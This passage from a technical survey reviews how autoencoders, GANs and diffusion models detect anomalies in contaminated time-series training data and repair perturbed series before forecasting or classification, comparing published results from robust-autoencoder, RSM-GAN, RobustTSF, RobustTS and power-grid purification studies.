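The claim that reconstruction error can detect anomalies has held up well, but the claim that more elaborate networks detect more of them is much weaker. PCA reconstruction, the oldest version of the idea, ranks at or near the top in the studies by Sarfraz and colleagues and by Liu and Paparrizos.

Other groups have roughly reproduced USAD's unadjusted F1 of 0.79 on SWaT. However, using the size of the input as the anomaly score does almost as well, so the figure is not evidence that the network learned anything useful. On the server data, USAD's published score is higher than a plain autoencoder's with adjustment, 0.938 against 0.828, but USAD trails by 0.16 to 0.30 on VUS-PR. On single-channel series, USAD still has a clear average lead, 0.36 against 0.26. This is only weak evidence that adversarial training helps, because the two models also differ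 in architecture. USAD's speed advantage over OmniAnomaly does not depend on these scoring rules.

OmniAnomaly's published F1 on the server data is 0.886, lower than the 0.896 obtained by using the size of the input as the anomaly score with the same adjustment. The model's second place on multi-channel series in TSB-AD is better evidence for it than its original results, although it leads a plain autoencoder by only about 0.01.

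MAD-GAN, BeatGAN and TadGAN do not appear in the comparisons by Kim, by Sarfraz or by Liu and Paparrizos, so their claims remain largely untested under stricter rules. MAD-GAN's best F1 on SWaT, 0.77, is no higher than the F1 from using the size of the input as the anomaly score, although the two studies prepared the data differently. BeatGAN's advantage over an autoencoder and DADA's lead over its 19 competitors both rest on affiliation-based F1. On that measure, the average scores of all 32 single-channel methods in TSB-AD lie between 0.77 and 0.89, and random numbers scored 0.70 in a synthetic example. Because scores fall in such a narrow range, DADA's lead of 0.2 to 1.4 points could easily disappear under another measure.

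## Experiments with contaminated training data

Most of the detectors described so far learn from data their developers assumed to be clean. An operator's archive may contain anomalies, and an autoencoder trained on it can learn to reproduce those anomalies instead of flagging or repairing them.

The risk from contaminated training data is easy to calculate for a linear autoencoder. Suppose the autoencoder can represent five patterns, and the weakest of the five normal patterns has a variance of 1. A fault shifts all 100 readings of a window by 2, a change of length 20 that is orthogonal to the normal patterns. If the fault occurs at random in 1 per cent of the training windows, it contributes a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 400, or about 4. The autoencoder therefore learns the fault in place of the weakest normal pattern. It then reproduces the fault without error and removes a real pattern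 from every clean window. If the same 1 per cent of windows are instead split equally among ten mutually orthogonal faults of that size, each fault contributes only about 0.4, and the autoencoder learns none of them.

The size of the anomalies matters as well as their number. Kieu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Explainable Autoencoders for Unsupervised Time Series Outlier Detection*, warn that even a few large outliers can distort the latent code, leaving some outliers with small reconstruction errors. *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) states that a high reconstruction error often no longer identifies outliers once they make up a larger fraction of the data.

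### The robust deep autoencoder

Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, allow the autoencoder to leave out part of its training data. Their model is a nonlinear version of robust PCA, which splits a data matrix into a part that a few patterns can describe and a sparse part, whose entries are mostly zero. Let each row of $X$ be a training example, such as a window. The model splits $X$ into $L$, which the autoencoder can reproduce, and $S$, which contains the exceptions:

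$$\min_{\mathrm{enc},\,\mathrm{dec},\,S}\; \|L-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(L))\| + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = L+S$$

The penalty $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $S$. Counting the non-zero entries would express the aim more directly, but minimising that count is too hard to compute. A small $\lambda$ penalises exceptions only lightly, so normal data end up in $S$ too. A very large $\lambda$ keeps every entry of $S$ at zero, which leaves an ordinary autoencoder.

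Training repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the current $S$ from $X$ to get $L$. In the first round, $S$ is zero.
2. Train the autoencoder on $L$ for a few epochs.
3. Replace $L$ with its reconstruction and set $S = X-L$.
4. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and set entries between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to zero.

The rounds end when $L+S$ is close to $X$ or stops changing. Zhou and Paffenroth observed convergence in their experiments but could not guarantee that it leads to the best solution.

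The six-point window illustrates the effect of the split. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the autoencoder's output has the fixed shape (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0) and that only its height is fitted. The received window is (0, 3, 11, 6, 3, 0), the true height is 3, and $\lambda$ is 1. In the first round, the fitted height is 4, which leaves a difference of (0, −1, 3, −2, −1, 0). Step 4 shrinks this to (0, 0, 2, −1, 0, 0). The second round therefore starts from (0, 3, 9, 7, 3, 0), and the fitted height falls to 3.8.

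| Round | Fitted height | Third reading of $S$ | Fourth reading of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 2.72 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |

In the end, $S$ contains only the faulty reading. The squared distance between the reconstruction and the clean window is 1.1, compared with 10 for the ordinary autoencoder. If $\lambda$ is 3 or more, $S$ stays empty and the height stays at 4.

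Zhou and Paffenroth assume that noise and outliers are essentially incompressible, so a short code cannot describe them. This holds for a single bad reading but not for a fault that recurs in the same form. The autoencoder trains on all of $X$ in the first round, so it can learn such a fault as another pattern before the method moves anything into $S$.

Zhou and Paffenroth's experiments used MNIST digits. In one, they inverted between 10 and 350 of the 784 pixels in every image and trained a robust and an ordinary autoencoder on the corrupted images alone. A classifier then tried to recognise the digits from the latent codes. With up to about 50 corrupted pixels, the two models did equally well. Between 80 and 300, the classifier's error was up to 30 per cent higher with the ordinary autoencoder's codes, and above 300 neither model produced useful codes. The robust model's reconstructions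 also looked cleaner, while the ordinary autoencoder reproduced the noise. Zhou and Paffenroth did not measure how far the reconstructions were from the original images, so the evidence for repair is only visual.

In the other experiment, the training data consisted of 4,859 images of the digit 4, contaminated with 265 images of other digits. This version of the model penalises whole rows of $S$, so it tends to remove entire images instead of single pixels. It reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for an isolation forest. Each method's main setting was chosen by its F1, which requires labels. The comparison also omitted an ordinary autoencoder, so it does not show how much the split contributed.

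### Robust autoencoders for time series

Kieu and colleagues apply the same split to a whole series, $T = T_L + T_S$. Their simpler model, RAE, uses a convolutional autoencoder to reproduce $T_L$, and the squared size of each reading in $T_S$ is its anomaly score. The dual model, RDAE, also arranges overlapping windows of the series as the columns of a matrix. An inner autoencoder smooths and splits this matrix. The model converts the two parts back into series, and an outer network refines them. The cycle then repeats with the cleaner series.

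Kieu and colleagues evaluated the methods on seven collections, training each method on data that included the outliers. They tried 200 random settings per method and reported the median result instead of the best, which is fairer than most procedures in the field. The table gives averages over the collections.

| Method | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Paffenroth's model | 0.211 | 0.591 |
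| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.215 | 0.601 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.217 | 0.591 |
| BeatGAN | 0.223 | 0.586 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.230 | 0.588 |
| Isolation forest | 0.232 | 0.617 |
| RAE | 0.251 | 0.636 |
| RDAE | 0.267 | 0.649 |

Guessing would give an average AUC-PR of about 0.11, so all the methods are weak here. Zhou and Paffenroth's model does no better than ordinary autoencoders, so the split alone is evidently not enough. Kieu and colleagues say the model scores lower than RAE and RDAE because it cannot represent dependence over time. The split does help in their own architecture, since removing it lowered both measures on the Yahoo data, where only 0.9 per cent of readings are outliers.

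They also varied the share of outliers in artificial series from 1 to 25 per cent. RAE and RDAE kept their accuracy as the share rose, while two ordinary autoencoders and two variational ones, including OmniAnomaly, lost accuracy quickly. But accuracy on these series was low to begin with. At 5 per cent, RDAE's AUC-ROC was 0.613 and the ordinary convolutional autoencoder's was 0.603.

In principle, $T_L$ is also a repaired version of the archive. Kieu and colleagues measured how simple it is but did not test how close it is to the undisturbed series. On the Yahoo data, a straight line approximated the $T_L$ of both models to within an error of 0.5, while the LSTM autoencoder's output needed a polynomial of degree 5. They regard this as a gain in explainability, but note that an output can be too simple to be accurate. A forecaster trained on $T_L$ might miss real detail that the split moved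 into $T_S$.

Other designs avoid splitting the raw series. *Anomaly Detection in Time Series with Robust Variational Quasi-Recurrent Autoencoders* (Kieu, Yang and colleagues) bases the training objective on robust divergences, which measure the difference between distributions while giving outliers less influence. *An Encode-then-Decompose Approach to Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the data after encoding instead of before.

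### RSM-GAN

Khoshnevisan and Fan (2019), in *RSM-GAN*, keep the contaminated data and add a second encoder to the model. Like MSCRED, their GAN reconstructs matrices of the average products between channels. Its generator is an autoencoder that turns an input $x$ into a reconstruction $x'$. The added encoder $E$ then encodes $x'$, and the generator's loss includes

$$50\,\|x-x'\| + \|\mathrm{enc}(x)-E(x')\|$$

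together with an adversarial term. The second distance is small if the input and its reconstruction have similar codes. Khoshnevisan and Fan expect this to keep similar inputs close together in the latent space, and cite an earlier image study in which training an extra encoder made a GAN more robust to contamination. The loss does not single out anomalies, however. If the model reproduces a recurring fault perfectly and the two encoders agree, both distances are zero.

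In *Improving Robustness on Seasonality-Heavy Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Khoshnevisan, Fan and Carvalho (2020) ran their contamination test on ten artificial channels based on sine waves, with one reading per minute for about two months. Each anomaly was a spike or dip that lasted between 5 and 60 minutes and affected two to six channels. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs.

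| Anomalies in training | Share of time points | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | MSCRED | RSM-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.273 | 0.063 | 0.822 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.43% | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.646 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.82% | 0.631 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.850 |
| 15 | 1.19% | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.627 | 0.873 |

MSCRED's score falls by almost 0.2 as contamination rises, while RSM-GAN's hardly changes. At the highest contamination level, the isolation forest has a higher F1 than RSM-GAN, although the paper describes RSM-GAN as better than every baseline at every level on all measures except recall. RSM-GAN still has slightly higher precision at that level (0.869 against 0.843) and scores better on a measure that rewards early alarms.

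The two classical methods improve as their training data become more contaminated. Their recall is 1 at every contamination level, but their false alarms fall, with the isolation forest's dropping from 26 per cent of normal readings to 0.25 per cent. This looks like an effect of the threshold. The forest's threshold may have been far too low when the training data contained no anomalies, in which case its poor results on clean data are weak evidence against the method.

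Differences between the test sets also make the results harder to compare across contamination levels. The share of anomalous readings varied, and the last test set contained 15 anomalies instead of 10. RSM-GAN had its lowest F1 at the mildest contamination, which suggests that these differences affect its score about as much as contamination does.

Even if RSM-GAN is more robust than MSCRED, the second encoder may not be the reason. The two models also differ in adversarial training, in an attention mechanism for seasonal patterns and in the scoring rule, which by itself raised RSM-GAN's F1 from 0.862 to 0.880 on clean data. Khoshnevisan and colleagues did not test RSM-GAN without the second encoder.

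Another experiment used four months of request counts for seven encryption keys. The training data contained five artificial anomalies, and the test data contained five artificial anomalies and four that a security expert had identified. RSM-GAN's F1 was 0.536, compared with 0.422 for the isolation forest and 0.218 for MSCRED. This is a clearer lead in a more realistic setting, although RSM-GAN found only 44 per cent of the anomalous readings.

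### seq2GMM

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Group Anomaly Detection for Quasi-Periodic Network Time Series*, look for whole series that differ from the rest of a group, such as abnormal heartbeats among normal ones. Their model, seq2GMM, cuts each series into segments and passes them through a recurrent autoencoder. It describes each segment by a vector $y$, which contains the latent code and two measures of how well the reconstruction matches the segment. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ normal distributions, to these vectors. The anomaly score is

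$$E(y) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where $\Phi_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the weight, mean and covariance matrix of each distribution. A segment with an unusual code can therefore get a high score even if the autoencoder reproduces it well.

Yang and colleagues injected anomalies into three training sets, up to about 10 per cent of the original size in the two larger ones. The smallest had only 12 series, so two anomalies amounted to 17 per cent. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent.

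| Data | Original training series | No anomalies | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalImages | 203 | 67.3 | 66.8 (10 added) | 66.4 (20 added) |
| ProximalPhalanxTW | 180 | 98.1 | 94.8 (9 added) | 94.2 (18 added) |
| TwoLeadECG | 12 | 93.2 | 91.7 (1 added) | 90.2 (2 added) |

The largest loss is 3.8 points. The paper's summary row gives 3.24 for that data set, but that is the loss at the lower contamination level. DADA's losses under random contamination were similarly small, though on a different measure. Yang and colleagues tested no other method on the contaminated sets, so an ordinary autoencoder might have lost just as little. If many anomalies have nearly the same code, one of the mixture's Gaussian distributions can also fit them, which lowers their anomaly scores.

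### Discarding or replacing suspect data

A simpler approach is to clean the archive before the final training run, either by replacing suspect readings or by dropping the windows that contain them. *RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares both options for forecasting.

Replacement follows a 1994 procedure called detection, imputation and retraining. A forecaster trains on the contaminated series and predicts each reading. If a reading is far from its prediction, the prediction replaces it, and a new forecaster trains on the corrected series. The first forecaster thus serves as the reconstruction model that repairs the training data. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure as very sensitive to the threshold and the type of anomaly.

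Their own method, RobustTSF, drops windows instead. It first computes a trend $s$ for the received series $\tilde{z}$ by solving

$$\min_s \sum_t|\tilde{z}_t-s_t| + \lambda\sum_t|s_{t-1}-2s_t+s_{t+1}|$$

RobustTSF fits a trend that stays close to the readings, with a penalty for changes of slope. It then drops a window if a reading at its end differs from the trend by at least 0.3 of the series' standard deviation. It checks only the end because anomalies there harm forecasts most. In a test on electricity data, a 20 per cent rate of missing readings at the end of the input windows raised the forecast error from 0.182 to 0.223, while the same rate at the start did not change it.

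The forecaster trains on the remaining windows using mean absolute error as the loss, since the targets may be wrong too. Suppose the correct target is 6, but 30 per cent of the time it is recorded as 11. A prediction of 7.5 minimises the expected squared error, whereas the correct value, 6, minimises the expected absolute error. For this kind of anomaly, the correct value still minimises the expected absolute error as long as fewer than half of the targets are wrong.

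The following table gives mean absolute errors on clean test data after the last training epoch, with 30 per cent of training readings perturbed. A "constant" anomaly adds a fixed amount to the reading, a "missing" one replaces it with a fixed value, and a "Gaussian" one adds large random noise.

| Training method | Electricity: constant | Missing | Gaussian | Traffic: constant | Missing | Gaussian |
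|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, squared error | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.255 | 0.235 | 0.451 | 0.304 |
| Plain, absolute error | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.219 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.234 |
| Replacement before retraining | 0.232 | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.230 | 0.281 | 0.223 |
| Replacement during training | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Dropping windows with a high loss | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.329 | 0.260 |
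| RobustTSF | 0.190 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.205 |

RobustTSF has the lowest error in every column. Selecting windows by the forecaster's own loss did worse on the traffic data than plain training with the absolute error, so dropping windows is not enough by itself. A window can have a high loss because it is contaminated, or because it is correct but hard to predict.

The choice of detector also matters. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the trend in RobustTSF with a forecaster's predictions, the best-epoch error for constant anomalies on the electricity data rose from 0.183 to 0.217. A detector that learns from the contaminated archive has already adapted to some of the contamination. An autoencoder used to filter its own training data would have the same problem, although the study did not test a reconstruction network.

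RobustTSF's advantage almost disappears when anomalies come in long runs. With a 90 per cent chance that an anomaly continues to the next step, RobustTSF's best-epoch error on the electricity data was 0.198, compared with 0.200 and 0.203 for the two replacement methods. A trend probably follows a long fault more closely than a short one, so fewer of the affected windows look suspect. Dropping windows can also remove rare but correct behaviour, so the forecaster never learns it.

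### Random injection and deliberate poisoning

The injection experiments suggest that a reconstruction model can still detect other anomalies reasonably well if only a small share of the archive contains scattered faults of varied form, and that some designs lose less accuracy than others. Many neglected archives may be contaminated in roughly this way.

An adversary who can alter training data can choose which faults to insert. In the linear example at the start of this section, the same number of contaminated windows was harmless when they contained ten different faults and harmful when they all contained the same one. Whether faults vary or repeat also matters for the defences. Zhou and Paffenroth's split relies on a short code being unable to describe the anomalies, seq2GMM relies on the anomalies being thinly spread in the latent space, and RobustTSF relies on them standing out from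 the trend.

Average detection scores can also hide the damage. Suppose a detector separates 20 kinds of anomaly perfectly from normal data, and contamination then makes it no better than guessing on one of them. If all 20 are equally common in the test, AUC-ROC falls only from 1 to 0.975. Several of seq2GMM's losses under random injection were larger than that, yet this detector would be useless against the one fault the adversary intended to hide. A test of poisoning therefore has to measure the error on that fault before and after contamination, which none of the injection experiments did.

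Direct evidence on deliberate poisoning is mixed. In a 2020 study, researchers found that an autoencoder that kept training on incoming data resisted poisoning. In a later study, a team that included some of the same researchers found attacks that worked. The earlier result therefore applies to the attacks tried at the time, not to autoencoders in general.

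## Experiments in repairing series before forecasting or classification

Repair is useful if the next model works well on the reconstruction, so most experiments measure the forecaster's or classifier's errors. Only a few measure how far the reconstruction is from the true series. Researchers first developed this kind of repair for images, where later attacks exposed a weakness that also matters for time series.

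### Image defences and adaptive attacks

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders to both flag and repair images. It rejected images with a large reconstruction error and gave the classifier reconstructions of the rest. Defense-GAN (2018) instead searched for a GAN latent code, as TAnoGAN does, and passed the resulting image to the classifier. DiffPure (2022) purified images with a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

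All three did well in their original tests, but adaptive attacks later weakened them. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet within months, using perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images inside the learned range of a GAN of the kind Defense-GAN relies on. A better search doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect search would return such an image unchanged.

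DiffPure is harder to attack because its output is random and depends on many steps. Nguyen and colleagues describe two standard workarounds. An attacker can average the gradient over many random runs, or replace a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. In 2023, Lee and Kim used a stronger gradient attack on DiffPure and found considerably lower accuracy than in the original tests.

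Purification still offers partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues' method correctly classified 44.23 per cent of attacked ImageNet photographs, 2.07 points more than the previous best defence, when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4/255. It took 1.08 seconds per image on a fast GPU, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for the previous best.

Purifiers also alter images that nobody has attacked. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared clean photographs with their purified versions using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are closer. DiffPure scored 25.5 decibels (dB), and a purifier trained on pairs of attacked and clean images scored 34.8 dB, which corresponds to a squared error about 8.5 times smaller.

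Chen and Lu attribute the damage partly to a difference in training data. Classifiers are usually trained on images with altered colours and orientations, whereas diffusion models are trained only on natural images and make unusual images look more like those. Repairing a time series could similarly distort rare but valid operating conditions.

### Repairing flagged series before a forecaster

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested repair on telephone traffic. They forecast the hourly call volume at 100 base stations in Milan, using seven weeks of data for training and one for testing. Each window has only three readings, from one, two and 24 hours before the forecast hour.

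The defence has three parts. A convolutional classifier labels each window as clean or perturbed, and a denoising autoencoder repairs the windows it flags. An ordinary LSTM forecaster, trained only on clean data, then receives the repaired windows along with the unflagged ones. The classifier learns from labelled examples of the attack and does not use reconstruction error.

Ilbert and colleagues compared this repair defence with the undefended forecaster and a second forecaster trained on perturbed windows. They also tested a switching defence, which sends flagged windows to the second forecaster instead of repairing them.

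The attacker uses ten steps of projected gradient descent and can change a reading by up to 30 per cent of the range of traffic in the training data. This is a large change, because the standard deviation of the data averages 26 per cent of that range. The attacker changes the inputs at test time and leaves the ordinary forecaster's training data alone. This makes the attack an adversarial perturbation rather than contamination, although Ilbert and colleagues call it "poisoning".

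On clean test data, the undefended forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.0173. Adversarial training raised it to 0.0509, switching to 0.0257 and repair only to 0.0190. This is a good result for repair, considering that the classifier labelled only 60.93 per cent of clean windows correctly and sent the other 39 per cent through the denoiser unnecessarily. These repairs account for the whole increase of 0.0017, so each one added about 0.0044 on average, or a quarter of the undefended forecaster's error.

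The results on perturbed data depend on how many windows the attacker changes and how many of the three readings are changed in each window. For the following table, the classifier was trained on smaller perturbations, up to 20 per cent of the range. This slightly lowered the error of repair on clean data, to 0.0188.

| Windows perturbed | Readings changed in each | Undefended | Adversarial training | Repair |
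|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.0212 | 0.0513 | 0.0251 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.0276 | 0.0518 | 0.0276 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.0367 | 0.0523 | 0.0347 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0272 | 0.0520 | 0.0312 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.0434 | 0.0532 | 0.0377 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.0662 | 0.0544 | 0.0507 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.0372 | 0.0532 | 0.0395 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.0690 | 0.0555 | 0.0495 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |

If the attacker changes only one reading per window, using no defence works best, even when every window is perturbed. Repair helps most when the attacker changes two readings per window, or all three in up to half of the windows. When the attacker changes every reading of every window, repair does clearly worse than adversarial training, with an error of 0.0760 against 0.0579. Interpolating between the last two groups of rows suggests that the two methods perform equally well when about 60 per cent of windows are perturbed.

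An attacker who controls the server that collects the data could attack all 100 stations at every hour, though Ilbert and colleagues consider such an attack implausible.

Repair does worse in that case largely because the classifier misses many of the perturbed windows. When all three readings move together, the window mostly shifts to a different level and still looks like ordinary traffic. The classifier detected only 56.5 per cent of these windows, so the other 43.5 per cent reached the forecaster unrepaired. If the missed windows had the average undefended error of 0.1145, the repaired ones had an average error of about 0.046, which is lower than with adversarial training. The denoiser may therefore be the stronger half of the defence. Repairing every window would have tested this, but the study didn't include that experiment.

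When the perturbation changed one reading, the classifier correctly labelled 61.2 per cent of clean windows and 67.6 per cent of perturbed ones, but 82.6 per cent of an equal mixture of the two. If it judged each window separately, it would score about 64 per cent on the mixture. Its output for one window may therefore depend on the others in the same batch, perhaps through batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using batch averages. If so, the defence could behave differently in operation depending on how many other stations are under attack.

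The size of the perturbation matters too. At 10 per cent of the range, with every reading in every window changed, repair lowered the error only from 0.0360 to 0.0327. At 40 per cent, with half the windows changed completely, adversarial training had an error of 0.0557, compared with 0.0840 for repair.

Ilbert and colleagues describe an attacker with complete knowledge, but their attack was not adaptive, because they computed every perturbation on the undefended forecaster, without the classifier or the denoiser. They had also trained the classifier and the denoiser on perturbations computed in the same way on the same forecaster.

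The adversarially trained forecaster is also a weak baseline. It was trained only on perturbed windows, whereas adversarial training often includes clean ones, and this probably explains much of its high error on clean data. But it too was tested on perturbations designed for a different forecaster, so its results under attack may overstate its robustness.

A defence that depends on flagging is vulnerable to attackers who choose when to attack. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, used a forecaster's estimated uncertainty to select fewer than 10 per cent of time steps for attack. The forecast error at those steps was up to 2.42 times as high as under a comparable attack without this selection. For fast gradient sign method attacks with a limit of 0.05 on household electricity data, selection also lowered the F1 score of a separate adversarial-input detector from 0.369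 to 0.165. They did not test a repair model, but a repair step relying on that detector would have missed many of the attacks or altered many clean readings.

Work on combined defences continues. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) proposes one for energy forecasting and applies it to large pretrained forecasters, including TimesFM.

### Repairing sensor faults of unknown type

A denoising autoencoder needs examples of the disturbance it will face. In *Robust Time Series Recovery and Classification Using Test-time Noise Simulator Networks*, Jeon, Lohit and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this need with RobustTS, a method that learns the disturbance from the faulty series themselves.

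RobustTS starts with a decoder $G$ that has learned to produce clean windows. An ordinary latent-code search compares the decoder's output directly with the received window. RobustTS puts a small second network, the noise simulator $N$, between the two. For $n$ received windows $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$, it solves

$$\min_{N,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\tilde{x}_j-N(G(z_j))\|^2$$

Each window has its own code $z_j$, but all the windows share one simulator $N$, which combines a convolutional network with a module that can shift a series in time or stretch it. The method alternates between improving the codes and improving the simulator, keeping the other fixed each time. If it works, $N$ imitates the fault and $G(z_j)$ is the repaired window.

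In the six-point example with the calibration fault, the received window (0, 4, 8, 8, 4, 0) lies in the learned range, so an ordinary search returns it unchanged. A simulator can learn to model the fault as multiplication by 4/3, and the repaired window then has the correct height of 3. But a height of 4 with no fault fits the received window equally well, so one window is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

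A batch of windows can sometimes identify the factor by which a fault has scaled the heights. Suppose the decoder can produce only heights from 1 to 5, and the clean batch covers that whole range. If the heights run from 1.33 to 6.67 after the fault, only a factor of 4/3 fits them all. If the clean heights run only from 2 to 3, the same fault is consistent with any factor between 0.8 and 2.67. The method therefore needs a batch varied enough to identify the factor.

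An extended version, RobustTS++, adds an autoencoder as a denoiser. To create training pairs, RobustTS++ applies the estimated fault to clean windows and repairs them with the same procedure. It then trains the autoencoder to correct the remaining differences between the repaired windows and the originals. Because the fault is estimated, no one has to specify it in advance.

Jeon and colleagues tested both versions on two data sets. One contains heart-rate and motion-sensor readings of people doing 12 everyday activities, and the other contains motion-capture recordings of 130 kinds of action. In the hardest test, they gave each window a randomly chosen fault, such as missing readings, noise or a wrong calibration, then randomly shifted and stretched the window in time. The table gives the activity classifier's percentage accuracy and, in brackets, the PSNR of the repaired series against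 the true one.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 4 | Person 6 | Motion capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 75.2 | 96.2 | 89.7 | 78.0 |
| Code search without simulator | 8.7 (20.7) | 11.5 (22.8) | 9.7 (22.2) | 0.9 (15.5) |
| Denoising autoencoder | 44.0 (25.4) | 73.1 (28.7) | 66.3 (27.6) | 27.0 (26.7) |
| RobustTS | 52.6 (25.0) | 71.4 (21.8) | 71.2 (25.3) | 38.9 (26.0) |
| RobustTS++ | 60.4 (25.4) | 76.9 (27.3) | 73.3 (26.0) | 41.4 (26.3) |
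| Augmented classifier | 22.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 18.1 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 17.8 | 18.5 | 24.3 | 4.2 |

The ordinary code search, which is essentially Defense-GAN's method, did little better than guessing among the 12 activities. Replacing a window with the closest one the model can produce evidently works poorly when faults shift, stretch or rescale the whole series.

A smaller distance to the true series did not always mean better classification. For person 4, RobustTS++ had a PSNR 1.4 dB lower than the denoising autoencoder, which makes its squared error nearly 40 per cent larger, but the classifier was right more often after RobustTS++. The same reversal occurred for person 6 and in the motion-capture data. A repair can evidently preserve the features a classifier uses while getting other details wrong, so reconstruction error and classification accuracy are not interchangeable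 measures.

Jeon and colleagues trained the denoising autoencoder on the types of fault that occurred in the test, which gave it an advantage and makes the lead of RobustTS++ more impressive. When the only fault was a shift and stretch in time, the denoising autoencoder did better than basic RobustTS for person 1, with 62.1 per cent against 58.5.

The results are more mixed against augmentation, which trains the classifier itself on artificially disturbed data. The figures in the table are averages for classifiers trained on only one type of fault. When the classifier was trained on all six types, RobustTS++ lost its clear lead for person 4 but stayed ahead on the motion-capture data. Augmentation can be a serious and much simpler alternative if engineers know which faults to expect. Adversarial training did badly here, but it prepares a classifier for small worst-case changes rather than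 gaps or time shifts.

RobustTS needs a batch of faulty windows before it can start, and it needed about 64 for good results on the motion-capture data. For the activity data, it ran 25 rounds of 25 code updates and 20 simulator updates, or 1,125 updates in all. Jeon and colleagues give no running times and didn't test undisturbed series, where the simulator might learn a fault that isn't there.

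### Diffusion purification of power-grid measurements

Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind RobustTSF, applied the DiffPure idea to data from phasor measurement units in *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*. These sensors record voltage and current across a power grid at synchronised times, here 30 times a second. The team used 2,468 recordings, each 12 seconds long, from 41 sensors in the western United States. A classifier sorts the recordings into normal operation, voltage events, frequency events and oscillations.

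According to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), an advantage of diffusion purifiers for images is that they can use a pretrained model instead of one trained on the specific data set. Cheng and colleagues had to train their own model on grid data. To save time, they use three large steps in the reverse process and add no new noise.

The table gives the classifier's F1 score as a percentage. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision.

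| Repair | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 94.1 | 42.4 |
| Event decomposition | 96.7 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 96.2 | 38.2 |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion | 96.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 91.4 |

Diffusion lowered F1 by only 0.6 points on clean data and kept it above 91 per cent under every attack. Singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the measurements, is a linear reconstruction method much like PCA. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it restored 81 per cent of the lost F1, compared with 94 per cent for diffusion. A simple linear repair thus achieved most of the benefit, though it lowered F1 more on clean data. The comparison includes no autoencoder or GAN,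 so it doesn't show whether diffusion is better than other neural reconstruction models.

All five attacks in the study, including one not in the table, target the classifier alone, so none of them is adaptive.

With the published settings, the defence also adds very little noise. It stops at the fourth of 20 noise levels, where $\alpha$ is about 0.993 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The fast gradient sign attack changes each of the 59,040 values in a window by 0.05, which moves the window a Euclidean distance of about 12. By the formula for diffusion purification, the noisy versions of the clean and perturbed windows are still almost 150 standard deviations apart, so the noise does not statistically hide the perturbation. It more probably disturbs a pattern that works only if it is exact, and the denoiser then removes part of what remains. An attacker who anticipates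 the noise could choose a pattern that is less sensitive to it.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the distance between a clean window and its perturbed copy shrinks if both go through the forward step with the same noise. The noise cancels out in the difference:

$$\|(\sqrt{\alpha}\,\tilde{x}+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon)-(\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon)\| = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\|\delta\|$$

At these settings, the distance falls by only about 0.3 per cent. It falls by the same proportion for any two windows, such as a voltage event and an oscillation, so this step does not favour the correct class. For the reverse process, the proof also assumes that the error of the noise-estimating network barely differs between the two windows. In the experiment, most of the reduction did occur early in the reverse process. But these distances are between two processed windows, so they do not measure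 how far a repaired window is from the true measurements, which an engineer would need to know before using the repaired values for anything else.

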